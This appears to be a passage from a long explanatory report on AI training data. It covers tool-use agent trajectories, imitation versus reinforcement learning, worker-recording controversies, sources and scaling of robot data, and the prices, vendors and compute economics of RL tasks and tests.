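Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, judge the steps as well. Their pipeline for agents that call software tools works as follows.

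1. The team collects tool descriptions and groups them by the service that offers them. It drops services with fewer than three tools and descriptions too vague to use, which leaves 19,036 tools from 1,585 services.
2. A language model proposes sequences of tools that could solve a task. A program records which tools follow each other, builds new sequences from these links, and checks that each tool would have the inputs it needs.
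3. The model writes requests that fit the sequences, then varies the wording, the requirements and the type of user. The team keeps requests that are clear, realistic and impossible to answer well without tools.
4. An agent attempts each request. Some tools really run, while a model imitates the others and makes 20 per cent of their calls fail, so that the trajectories include recovery from errors.
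5. Models score how well the agent understood the request, planned its work, understood each tool's reply and planned after each reply. They also score the share of calls that worked, the share that were necessary, and the final answer. The average of these seven scores is the trajectory's quality.

An average can hide a serious fault, since an attempt with six perfect scores and a zero for its final answer still gets 0.86. The answer score measures whether the answer fits the request and the tool outputs, so an answer can score well and still be wrong.

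The team fine-tuned on the trajectories, then used RL on separate tasks whose tools ran as code. The table shows scores for the 14-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Original | After fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, multi-turn part | 44.5% | 48.5% | 58.1% |
| The BFCL tasks with a missing tool | 39.5% | 25.5% | 56.0% |
| ACEBench | 51.7% | 67.7% | 69.0% |

Fine-tuning made the model worse at detecting that it lacked a tool, probably because the examples nearly always showed an agent using the tools it had. During RL, the team added irrelevant tools to each task, so the model also had to learn which ones to ignore.

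*CoTrace* (2026) adds to the evidence that trajectories work best in the framework that produced them. It describes a system that alternately improves an agent's model and its framework. Fine-tuning on 149 to 308 successful trajectories pooled from several trial frameworks never improved the model enough for the system to keep the result. After fine-tuning on 30 to 50 successful trajectories from the framework in use, the model solved six more of 102 test tasks, while repeated runs varied by about two. The system retires a task only when the agent can solve it and the training data already includes a successful attempt.

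Fine-tuning normally teaches a model to reproduce the agent's actions and uses the environment's outputs only as context. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict those outputs too. This made little difference before RL. After RL, a model with 8 billion parameters trained this way was slightly less reliable on a single try, but its chance of solving a task at least once in 16 tries was 3.4 points higher.

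### Imitation and RL on the same tasks

Researchers often say that RL teaches general skills while imitation teaches a model to memorise. Hou and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. RL raised its average score on mathematics tests from 42.7 to 50.9 and on more general tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem gave similar results in mathematics but smaller gains on the general tests.

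In that comparison, RL had more data because it used eight attempts per problem. The gap nearly closed when Hou and colleagues fine-tuned on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as RL had produced. Adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions closed it, perhaps because many of them contained correct steps. Fine-tuning on a mixture of 90 per cent solutions from the RL-trained model and 10 per cent from a larger model did better than RL. Imitation can therefore transfer what a model has learned through RL, but in this case it required running RL first.

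The evidence on agents is more mixed. In *CoTrace*, a model with 9 billion parameters gained six tasks from fine-tuning and seven from RL, while a model with 4 billion parameters gained none from fine-tuning and 12 from RL. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave both methods similar compute and found that both agents got worse when the tools changed. The fine-tuned agent relied on familiar tool names and sequences. The RL agent understood the tools better but often failed to recognise impossible tasks, because its reward covered only answers and their format, which gave it little incentive to learn when to stop.

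Imitation also damages a model's earlier abilities more than reinforcement learning does. *RL's Razor* (2025) found this when both methods used the same prompts, including in a test of tool use, and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found it across several model families and sizes.

### Recording people at work

Screen recordings could supply the clicks and corrections that finished documents leave out. But recordings are rarely labeled with what the person was trying to do or whether they succeeded, so someone has to add an instruction and judge the result. Even then, the recordings can be used only for imitation learning, not reinforcement learning.

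Meta tried to collect such data from its own employees with the Model Capability Initiative, a tool announced in April 2026 that would log their keystrokes and mouse clicks. The company said its models needed "real examples of how people actually use" computers (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) says the tool also took screenshots, and cites a report in The Verge that Meta's chief technology officer told an employee there was no way to opt out on a work laptop.

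A petition against the programme gathered more than 1,500 signatures. By early June, Meta was letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought it unlikely that Meta would grant every request. Later that month, Meta decided to pause the programme while it investigated security concerns, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech*. In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that Meta had suspended the programme after protests and a leak that exposed collected data inside the company. Accounts conflict on whether Meta ever trained a model on the recordings.

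Even a willing employee can't consent for the colleagues and customers whose messages appear on the screen. Deleting their names protects them but can make a trajectory useless, for example if the agent has to find a particular customer. Giving each person one invented name throughout would preserve the task, but the program replacing the names would have to catch every mention, including those in screenshots.

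Product logs raise similar problems. Barber and Denain mention that the company behind Cursor, a coding tool, can build training tasks from its users' data. Such logs may show which changes a programmer kept, a useful sign of success. They may also contain an employer's private code, which the programmer may have no right to share.

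## Data for robots

To learn to fold a shirt, a robot needs a record of what a robot sensed at each moment and what it did next. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes a typical training example, in which the model receives camera images and the robot's state at one moment and has to predict the next actions, for instance as joint angles.

A full record of a robot's movements contains images, joint positions, forces and the commands sent to the motors, all timed by the same clock. An ordinary video of a person folding a shirt contains only the images. If a gripper stops 3 millimetres short of a command to close fully, it is probably holding cloth, even if the cloth is hidden from the camera. Timing matters because an arm moving at 50 centimetres a second will appear 10 centimetres from its true position if the images lag by a fifth of a second.

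Data from one robot also fits another poorly. Joint angles from an arm with seven joints are of little use on an arm with six, and a two-fingered gripper can't copy a hand that rolls a hem between finger and thumb. Developers therefore often record where the hand is instead of how the joints are bent. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 numbers, which give each hand's position, orientation and openness. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also tracks all ten fingertips and uses 108 numbers.

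Even these numbers can conflict, because one dataset's vertical axis may point up and another's down, so the same number can mean raising or lowering the hand. *Open-HumanWAM* compares two models trained on the same 1,000 hours of recordings from four sources. The coordinates were aligned for only one model. The team tested both on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulation of a two-armed robot with 50 tabletop tasks. With unfamiliar backgrounds, the model trained on aligned coordinates succeeded 52.2 per cent of the time and the other 43.2 per cent. All four sources recorded human hands. Combining data from different robots would add to the problem, because their bodies differ.

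### Teleoperation

In teleoperation, a person steers a real robot through the task.

1. The operator sets out the scene, such as a crumpled shirt on a table.
2. The operator moves a set of controls, and the robot's arms follow.
3. A computer records the images, joint positions and commands.
4. The operator resets the scene and repeats the task, and reviewers later discard the poor attempts.

The data matches the robot that recorded it, so nothing is lost if the developer trains that same robot on it. But operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work clumsy. Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings end up useful. The work is also repetitive. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee.

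*HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of ALOHA, a cheap two-armed robot station, at about $20,000. Over three years of 2,000 hours each, that is $3.33 an hour, which is probably less than the operator's wage. In the paper's 100-hour samples, robot data contained about 80 trajectories per hour, while human video contained about 450. Robot arms move slowly and spend much of the time idle.

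Early collections were small. Open X-Embodiment, from 2023, pooled 60 datasets from 22 types of robot, but its million or more trajectories total only 2,000 to 3,000 hours. For DROID, released in 2024, 50 people spent a year collecting 350 hours of data in 564 places, or seven hours per person.

Chinese centres have since organised teleoperation like factory work. One in Wuhan employs 40 trainers and produces more than 20,000 usable items a day, according to People's Daily Online's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026). That is about one item per trainer per minute over an eight-hour day. Zhang (2026), in *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads*, describes a larger centre with more than 150 robots in 40 configurations, so its data depends less on any one robot design.

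### Hand-held grippers and wearable devices

A person can also do the task directly, holding a copy of the robot's gripper with a camera attached. Software reconstructs the gripper's path from the images, and a sensor or visible markers show how far the gripper is open. Another program calculates the joint angles that would take a robot's gripper along the same path, and the developer drops movements the arm can't make. The person can feel the cloth and work at a normal speed. The recording doesn't include motor commands, and it includes grip force only if the device has force sensors.

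The start-up Generalist AI has built one of the largest collections of robot training data recorded with devices that people wear or carry. In November 2025, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of recordings, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. Recording 10,000 hours a week would take 250 people working 40 hours each.

By April 2026 Generalist had half a million hours of data and a new model, GEN-1. The company says the base model learned from data collected with low-cost wearable devices, without any robot data. It then needed about one hour of robot data for each task. GEN-1 succeeded 99 per cent of the time at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-0 averaged 64 per cent on these three tasks, and a model without pretraining averaged 19 per cent. GEN-1 also had more compute and better algorithms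 than GEN-0, so more data explains only part of the improvement. The company acknowledges that GEN-1 falls short of 99 per cent on some other tasks.

### First-person human video

Video from a camera on someone's head needs no gripper. *Open-HumanWAM* describes how to turn it into training data.

1. Collect first-person video with the position of each wrist, either measured by a headset or estimated from the images.
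2. Remove clips in which the hands are out of view, the tracking jumps or nothing happens. This cut about 104,000 hours to 50,000.
3. Convert every position to the same coordinates.
4. Turn the distance between thumb and index finger into a gripper setting from 0 (closed) to 1 (open).
5. Train a model to predict the coming images and hand movements, then fine-tune it on demonstrations from the target robot.

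The hand movements matter much more than the raw video. After the same amount of training on 1,000 hours of video, a model that learned only to predict images succeeded on 13.0 per cent of RoboTwin attempts with new backgrounds, compared with 34.8 per cent for a model that also trained on hand movement data for half of the footage.

Human video still lacks touch and joint torques (turning forces), as O'Shei (2026) points out in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*. It also rarely includes the close view that a robot's wrist cameras provide. In one *Open-HumanWAM* test, adding wrist cameras during robot training lowered the success rate with new backgrounds from 46.1 to about 33 per cent. A different model design avoided most of this loss.

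Some robot developers use video already on the web, where an extra hour is cheap to obtain but takes compute to process. Others pay people to record new video. Zhou (2026), in *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings*, reports that Chinese companies are mobilising large numbers of people for this work. Egocentric-100K, a public dataset, has about 100,000 hours of video from 14,228 factory workers, an average of about seven hours each.

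Dyna Robotics used more than a million hours of human video for its DYNA-2 model. The table compares the main collections, including the one used in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2026). Most of the figures for robot collections come from *HumanScale*.

| Collection | Hours | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DROID | 350 | Robot arms steered by 50 people |
| AgiBot World | 2,976 | 100 robots |
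| Physical Intelligence's π₀ | Over 10,000 | Seven types of robot |
| Beijing centre | Nearly 30,000 | More than 150 robots |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Over 100,000 | Real-world trajectories |
| GEN-1 | Over 500,000 | People with wearable devices |
| NVIDIA's Human-1M | 1 million, of which 100,000 are public | People with head and hand tracking |
| DYNA-2 | Over 1 million | First-person human video |

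### Simulation and generated video

To simulate shirt folding, an engineer builds digital models of the robot, the table and the cloth, including their weight and friction. A program calculates how everything moves after each command and records the exact joint positions and forces. It can vary the lighting and the starting position and run many copies at once, so compute and the number of modelled objects limit how much data it produces.

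Simulations used to train robots must get the physics right. Goldberg (2025) says in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that simulation works well for walking and flying but is unreliable for handling objects. Contact depends on tiny deformations and on friction that changes across a surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.

Developers could instead train a video model to predict what will happen. The model receives a first image, a description and the planned hand movements, and generates the frames that follow. Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026), in *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, trained such models on 300 to 30,000 hours of human video. They scored from 0 to 1 how well the generated hands and handled objects overlapped with those in the real video.

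Hands became accurate much sooner than objects. When the team drew the arm and hand skeleton into the input, training on 1,000 hours of video produced more accurate hands than training on 30,000 hours without it. Object accuracy levelled off far below hand accuracy. In one example, the hands are almost exactly right, but the paper they are folding has the wrong shape throughout. A robot that practised on such video might see a neatly folded shirt where real cloth would have slipped. Changing the training to focus on moving objects helped, but a large gap remained.

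### Robots' own attempts

A robot can also learn from its own attempts if a person or a sensor judges the results. The data matches the robot exactly and includes its mistakes, but someone has to reset the task after each success, for example by crumpling a shirt the robot has just folded. Generalist partly credits this kind of learning for GEN-1's speed. With GEN-1, a robot assembles a box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 seconds with GEN-0, and can work faster than the people who demonstrated the task.

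Robots doing paid work collect data while customers cover much of the cost. Goldberg reports that Ambi Robotics machines gathered 22 robot-years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages, or about 520 packages per hour of data. The machines drop a package a few times an hour, and human operators then step in. The data lacks variety, since sorting packages doesn't teach a robot other tasks, such as folding shirts.

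### Hours, variety and success

Success usually rises by a similar number of points each time the hours of human video grow tenfold. *Open-HumanWAM* fits RoboTwin results to

S = a + b × log₁₀ H

where S is the success rate, H is the hours of human video, and a and b are constants. The table shows the results for the team's better model design. Every model also learned from 50 robot demonstrations per task, recorded in one plain scene.

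| Human video | Same scene | New backgrounds | New backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table height |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 hours | 87–89% | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 50,000 hours | 87–89% | 73.2% | 42.9% |

Human video therefore helped the robot cope with change but hardly affected its performance in a familiar scene. The scores are slightly inflated because the team picked the best version of each model separately for each test. The pattern also held on a real robot. When the team changed the tablecloth and lighting, the robot completed 27 of 40 attempts after pretraining on human video and 1 of 40 without it.

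Other teams found similar trends on real robots. Performance kept rising as training data increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours in *EgoScale* (2026) and from 0 to 7,831 hours in *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026). *ZEGO* (2026) cites results for DYNA-2, whose average score on 14 tasks rose from 20 to 53 per cent as data increased from 1,000 to 1 million hours. Many news reports instead gave a rise from 20 to between 80 and 90 per cent, but those figures come from a single manufacturing task, according to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*.

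*Open-HumanWAM* compares two series of datasets to separate the effect of variety from that of volume. In the first, the number of tasks and scenes grew with the hours, from 62 tasks and 222 scenes at 100 hours to 2,288 tasks and 2,953 scenes at 5,000 hours. The second had the full range of tasks and scenes at every size. Success rose more steeply in the first series, and the paper concludes that developers should expand variety and hours together.

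Both series end with the same 5,000 hours, so the steeper line mainly reflects a lower start. Over this range, added volume raised scores more than added variety did. By a rough calculation from the published scores, the extra variety added about 8 points at 100 hours with new backgrounds, while going from 100 to 5,000 hours with the same tasks and scenes added about 20.

Yuan and colleagues found prediction errors 2.8 to 5.7 times higher with one source of human video than with a similar amount from several sources, though they say the gap also reflects a difference in robot data. Generalist concludes that quality and diversity matter more than volume. The errors it published for eight pretraining datasets differ by less than 5 per cent within each group of tasks, which is weak support for such a general claim.

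### Whether human video replaces robot hours

An hour of human video can be more useful for pretraining than an hour of robot data. On the RoboTwin benchmark with new backgrounds, a model pretrained on 1,000 hours of human video succeeded 48.2 per cent of the time, compared with 45.6 per cent for one pretrained on 5,000 hours of robot data. Much of the difference is explained by people working faster. The 1,000 hours of video contained about 589,000 clips, whereas 5,000 robot hours at 80 trajectories an hour would contain 400,000.

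*HumanScale* compared models pretrained on 5,000 hours of human video with models pretrained on 5,000 hours of robot data, measuring how well they predicted a real robot's actions. The error was 20 per cent lower with human video on unfamiliar tasks but only 6 per cent lower on familiar ones. The paper also reports 90 per cent success with unfamiliar objects on a real robot, but that result is less relevant because the comparison was with a model pretrained on neither.

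Human video also reduces the number of robot demonstrations needed for each task. In tests with new backgrounds, a model pretrained on 5,000 hours of human video did better after five demonstrations per task than a model without pretraining did after 50.

Robot data is still necessary. When the *Open-HumanWAM* team added 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data, average success on 20 real tasks without task-specific training rose from 20.0 to 30.5 per cent, but the robot still failed more than two-thirds of the time. Physical Intelligence roughly doubled performance on four tasks by adding human video in fine-tuning, but its robot data already covered the basic skills. In the egg-sorting task, for example, the robot data covered placing eggs in cartons, and the human video showed which colours went where. According to *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action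 Models* (2025), human data is more useful after diverse pretraining.

Human video helps least with fine finger work. Yuan and colleagues increased human video a hundredfold, to about 1,850 hours, while keeping robot data fixed. Errors in predicting the wrist's position fell by 10 to 20 per cent, but errors for wrist rotation and fingertips did not fall consistently. Success rates in a simulated kitchen rose from 38.3 to 43.8 per cent for one model and from 39.6 to 45.4 per cent for another. Each rate comes from 240 attempts, so either model's gain, taken alone, could be due to chance.

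### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley and co-founder of Ambi, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest dataset from teleoperated robots reported by August 2025 held about one year of data and took less than a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much robot data as a large vision-language model uses would take about 100,000 years. Goldberg expects general-purpose robots to arrive eventually, but doubts that investors will wait until then.

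The size of the gap depends heavily on how one compares robot data with text. The table shows how many robot-years of nonstop recording it would take to match the 33 trillion tokens used to train the larger DeepSeek V4 model. The first row assumes that a person reads 250 words a minute and that a word is 1.3 tokens.

| What counts as equal to an hour of robot data | Tokens per hour | Robot-years needed |
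|---|---|---|
| The text a person can read in an hour | 19,500 | 193,000 |
| Video at 30 tokens a second | 108,000 | 35,000 |
| Ten images a second at 256 tokens each | 9.2 million | 410 |

Robots that record for 2,000 hours a year, about what one full-time operator works, would need 4.4 times as long. The last row understates the gap because successive images of a shirt are nearly identical. None of the rows measures how much a robot learns from an hour of recording, and nobody has shown that robots need as much data as language models.

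Collection has also sped up. Generalist's 10,000 hours a week amount to 59 years of data every year. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years, or about 11 years if the rate doubled annually. However, Generalist's data are mostly recordings of people, while Goldberg's estimate was for data with robot commands.

Generalist's scaling curves show errors still falling as the data grows, so more data would still help, although the company declared in 2025 that robotics was "no longer limited by data". DYNA-2's average score rose by about 11 points per tenfold increase in human video. If that continued, gaining the next 33 points through volume alone would take a billion hours of video, or about 114,000 years. Better algorithms or more varied data could reduce the amount needed.

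Using human video is the best-supported reply to Goldberg, who considered hand movements extracted from online videos too imprecise to be reliable. More than 80 per cent of the video in *Open-HumanWAM* came from the internet and had only estimated wrist positions, yet the video improved success on real robots. But Yuan and colleagues' fingertip results suggest that Goldberg's objection still holds for delicate work.

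Simulation has advanced too. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that researchers now use NVIDIA's tools to teach robots to align gears, connect cables and assemble small parts. Rigid parts like gears are easier to simulate than cloth, so this progress answers only part of Goldberg's objection.

Goldberg proposes putting robots to work sooner by combining learned models with conventional engineering, such as explicit motion planning. The robots would then collect data while working and gradually take on related tasks, as Ambi's robots moved from sorting packages to stacking them. At Ambi's average of 5.5 robot-years of data a year, collecting 100,000 robot-years would take about 18,000 years, so the plan depends on far larger fleets. It also needs jobs that robots can already do well enough for someone to pay for them, and few of these are household jobs such as folding shirts.

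## Prices, contracts and spending compared with compute

Developers can order most digital training data from a vendor, but they rarely publish what they pay. The known prices come from interviews, job advertisements and leaked company documents.

### Tasks, applications and expert time

The table gives the main prices reported in 2026.

| Item | Price | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| One RL task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain, January |
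| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel, January |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain, January |
| Exclusive use of a task or environment | Four to five times the non-exclusive price | Barber and Denain, January |
| Contract between a developer and a vendor | Often six or seven figures a quarter | Barber and Denain, January |
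| An hour of a civil rights attorney's time | $400 | PYMNTS, October |

The $20,000 tasks involve especially complex software engineering. A developer buys a website copy once and can reuse it for later models, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. If a copy supports 200 tasks, a $20,000 copy adds $100 to the cost of each task and a $300,000 copy adds $1,500. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many of the cheap copies are hastily generated and full of bugs, which can make them a poor bargain.

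*The data industry is still immature*, a later set of notes on Chinese AI developers, gives a much higher figure. It says Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly spend over $1 million on each RL environment and hundreds of millions of dollars a year in total. These numbers are second-hand, and "environment" has no fixed size. A bundle of 1,000 tasks at $1,000 each would also cost $1 million, so the higher figure doesn't show that prices have risen.

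Large simulated workplaces can plausibly cost that much, however. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes a set of test tasks for which Mercor hired 256 professionals, including former consultants and bankers, to spend five to ten days building invented companies. That is roughly 10,000 to 20,000 hours of work, which would cost $1 million to $2 million at an assumed $100 an hour.

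Expert pay explains much of the price of an ordinary task. If writing a GDPval task takes as long as doing it, the writing and the five reviews take about 16 hours of expert time. That time costs about $760 at $47 an hour, the wage implied by the estimate of GDPval's reviewing costs, and $6,400 at $400 an hour, before the vendor adds its margin. Tasks that sell for less than $2,000 must therefore use experts who charge less than $400 an hour or take much less time.

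Pay is far lower in China. Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) reports that platforms run by Alibaba and ByteDance pay professionals 100 to 500 yuan (about $15 to $74) for tasks that can take hours.

### The compute spent on one task

Buying a task is only part of its cost, because the model must then attempt it many times. In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated that developers would soon spend $2,400 on compute for each task. All three work at Mechanize, a start-up that sells RL tasks to developers. Their calculation multiplies four numbers:

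C = T × P × G × U

T is the number of tokens in one attempt, in millions. P is the price of a million tokens, G is the number of attempts each time a developer uses the task, and U is the number of uses. With their figures,

C = 0.5 × $15 × 64 × 5 = $2,400

The attempt length of 500,000 tokens is a projection. Attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks averaged about 20,000 tokens, and the team estimated from experience that attempts at the newest training tasks took about 100,000. Epoch AI had found that lengths were growing fivefold a year, which would bring them to 500,000 a year later. With attempts of 100,000 tokens, the same calculation gives $480. The $15 was the public price per million tokens of Grok 4 output, and 64 is the group size the team gives for DeepSeek-R1. The five uses include research experiments and final training runs.

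The next table varies the token price and the number of attempts, keeping 500,000 tokens and five uses.

| Price per million tokens | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $300 | $600 | $2,400 | $4,800 |
| $5 | $100 | $200 | $800 | $1,600 |
| $1.50 | $30 | $60 | $240 | $480 |

The token price is the most doubtful of these numbers. Erdil and colleagues use the public price because a developer could have sold the same computing capacity to customers. That is reasonable when customers want all of the developer's capacity, but when chips would otherwise be idle, the real cost is closer to the cost of running them. A record of an attempt also includes replies from tools, which the model reads but doesn't write, and reading usually costs less than writing. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the compute for updating the model's weights,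 and tasks with several agents would cost more.

So $2,400 is one plausible figure for an expensive model with large groups of attempts. A developer using a cheap model and groups of eight attempts might spend $30, much less than the task itself costs.

### Whether better tasks are worth the money

Erdil and colleagues argue that data and compute are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. A developer who saves money on a training task and then spends thousands of dollars on compute to run it wastes most of that compute if the model learns little from the task.

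Suppose a developer has $1 million and can choose between tasks that cost $100 and better ones that cost $1,000.

| Compute per task | Cheap tasks it can afford | Better tasks it can afford | How much more each better task must teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | 400 | 294 | 1.36 times as much |
| $60 | 6,250 | 943 | 6.6 times as much |

When compute is expensive, paying ten times as much for each task reduces the number of tasks by only about a quarter. If compute is cheap, the more expensive tasks have to be far better to justify their price. The argument for paying more for better tasks is therefore sound for the largest models but weaker for small ones, and it depends heavily on the token price.

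The team went further and forecast that spending on data per task would rise in proportion to spending on compute. It expected that within about a year, developers would pay a few thousand dollars for each task used to train their flagship models. The forecast depends on a $5,000 task being better than a $2,000 one, which isn't guaranteed if the extra money only pays for more reviews of the same idea. A company that sells carefully made tasks also benefits if customers believe the forecast.

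Prices in 2026 give the forecast little support. In January, five months after it was made, the usual range was still $200 to $2,000. *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a later discussion between Niederman, Yang and Erdil, all of Mechanize, describes developers buying large numbers of cheaper training tasks. Yang attributes this to RL learning little from each example and so needing many of them. Erdil, who helped make the forecast, adds that a typical run uses each task only a couple of times, because repeating it too often would leave too little variety. Using a task less often also reduces the compute spent on it, from the $2,400 for five uses to $960 for two.

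The forecast looks wrong for ordinary tasks, but it may still come true for the most demanding ones. Erdil says that tasks built from public repositories and their existing tests worked a year earlier, but models have become too good for them. Replacing them with longer and less clearly specified tasks should raise the price of a useful task. No source gives a reliable average price for autumn 2026 to test the forecast against.

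### Why tests cost more than training tasks

Niederman and colleagues say developers pay more for each test case than for each training task, even though both contain an instruction, an environment and a verifier. A developer tests hundreds of unreleased intermediate versions of a model, and runs each test many times to reduce noise. Running one test case 50 times on each of 200 versions would take 10,000 attempts. At 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, each attempt would cost $7.50 and the total would be $75,000, about 31 times the $2,400 for a training task. A faulty test can also lead researchers to choose the wrong training method.

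Developers could save a lot of money by having models write the tests. Wan and colleagues did this for less than $1,000, compared with their estimate of at least $566,000 for reviewing GDPval's tasks. A language model can write questions that resemble professional work, but developers would lose what experts draw from their own experience, such as a client's strange request.

Generated tests are most likely to miss unusual cases. Erdil gives the example of someone who accidentally pastes a whole document into a password box and freezes the website. A model asked to test the box is unlikely to include this case unless people have already run into the problem and written about it.

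Mechanize has seen something similar in its own benchmark, which gives models 24 hours to write a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. The models can compare their program with a perfect reference copy. Most only test whether a game starts, some press a button or two to get past the opening menu, and none plays the game. Their programs usually start games well but go wrong once someone plays them. The benchmark tests programming rather than exam writing, and Mechanize sells tests written by people, but the results show how a model can check its own work and still miss problems a user would notice in minutes.

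Generating questions therefore saves money when a developer needs broad coverage of familiar problems, but the generated questions leave out much of what the developer wants to know when judging whether a model is ready for professional work. A sensible compromise is to generate many questions and pay experts to add the awkward cases, though Wan and colleagues' estimate doesn't include the cost of adding them.

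### The vendors

Mercor's accounts give the clearest view of the market. The Information saw documents showing that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in the whole of 2025. About 91 per cent of the first-half revenue came from companies that make AI models. The company's main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Gross revenue is everything customers pay, including the money Mercor passes on to its expert contractors. The contractors receive about two thirds of it, according to 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese account of the same documents, so a developer pays about $150 for every $100 they receive. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after contractor pay and other direct costs, rose from about 27 per cent in 2025 to 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

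These figures also suggest that $400 an hour is unusual. Two thirds of $614 million is about $409 million, or $15.7 million a week. Split among the roughly 30,000 professionals who work through Mercor each week, that is about $525 each, which would pay for less than an hour and a half of work at $400 an hour.

Investors expect the business to keep growing. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*). The round includes an offer to buy employees' shares, so not all of the money is new funding for the company. Mercor's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) had passed $2 billion in June.

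Depending on a few large customers is risky. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Meta stopped working with Mercor after the data breach. Mercor is now trying to sell to other kinds of company. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that businesses will increasingly train open models for their own work, and Mercor would supply the tasks and tests. The company told investors that model makers should provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. In July it bought Deeptune, a start-up that had copied hundreds of business applications for agents to practise on.

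Kourabi and Patel put Scale AI's 2024 revenue at more than $1.4 billion and Surge's annualized revenue in January 2026 at close to $1 billion. They also counted more than 35 companies selling RL environments, most of which had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers.

Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new company's first customer. Kourabi and Patel think it wants many competing vendors so that prices fall. OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more on data overall. Google can train agents on its own spreadsheet, document and map apps instead of paying for imitations.

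Developers are also doing more of the work themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing". A developer with its own team avoids paying the vendor's margin and doesn't reveal what it plans to train next. It also knows more than any vendor about some subjects, such as AI research. In-house teams are slower, though, because a vendor already has people it can assign to a project. Vendors' revenue understates how much developers spend on data because it excludes in-house salaries.

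### Sales to Chinese developers

American data vendors also sell to Chinese AI developers. Forbes reported in August 2026 that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with US data companies. The evidence is thin because, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers all kinds of data labelling, with no separate amount for RL environments.

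In November, the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine vendors to work for Chinese developers, but did not establish that all of them had sold environments. It reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these helped greatly with Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and is seeking Chinese developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

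Chinese developers make these purchases even though Chinese professionals will write tasks for a small fraction of American pay, apparently because they lack organisations that can turn such work into reliable training data. *The data industry is still immature* reports that they find the quality of outside data relatively poor and usually prefer to build their own. Ready-made American data may also save them time in testing training methods. Investors seem to expect Chinese vendors to catch up. The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* describes one valued at $1 billion with only $30 million in orders.

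Dagher wants the US government to ban direct sales of training data to listed Chinese developers by extending existing rules on personal data. Some data would still reach those developers because it is easy to copy, but Dagher argues that vendors have few customers and could check their identities. The strongest objection may be that Chinese developers already build much of their data themselves. A ban would slow them down and raise their costs, but the evidence doesn't show by how much.

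### Data budgets beside compute budgets

Compute costs far more than data. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier, it had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following 12 months. At the 2026 rate, $1 billion would cover about nine days of compute. Some of that compute presumably served customers, so the comparison exaggerates the gap in research spending.

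Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. Mercor's sales to all model makers in the first half of 2026 came to about $559 million, or 6 per cent of half that projected spending ($9.5 billion). This percentage leaves out other vendors' sales, which would raise it, and other developers' compute, which would lower it.

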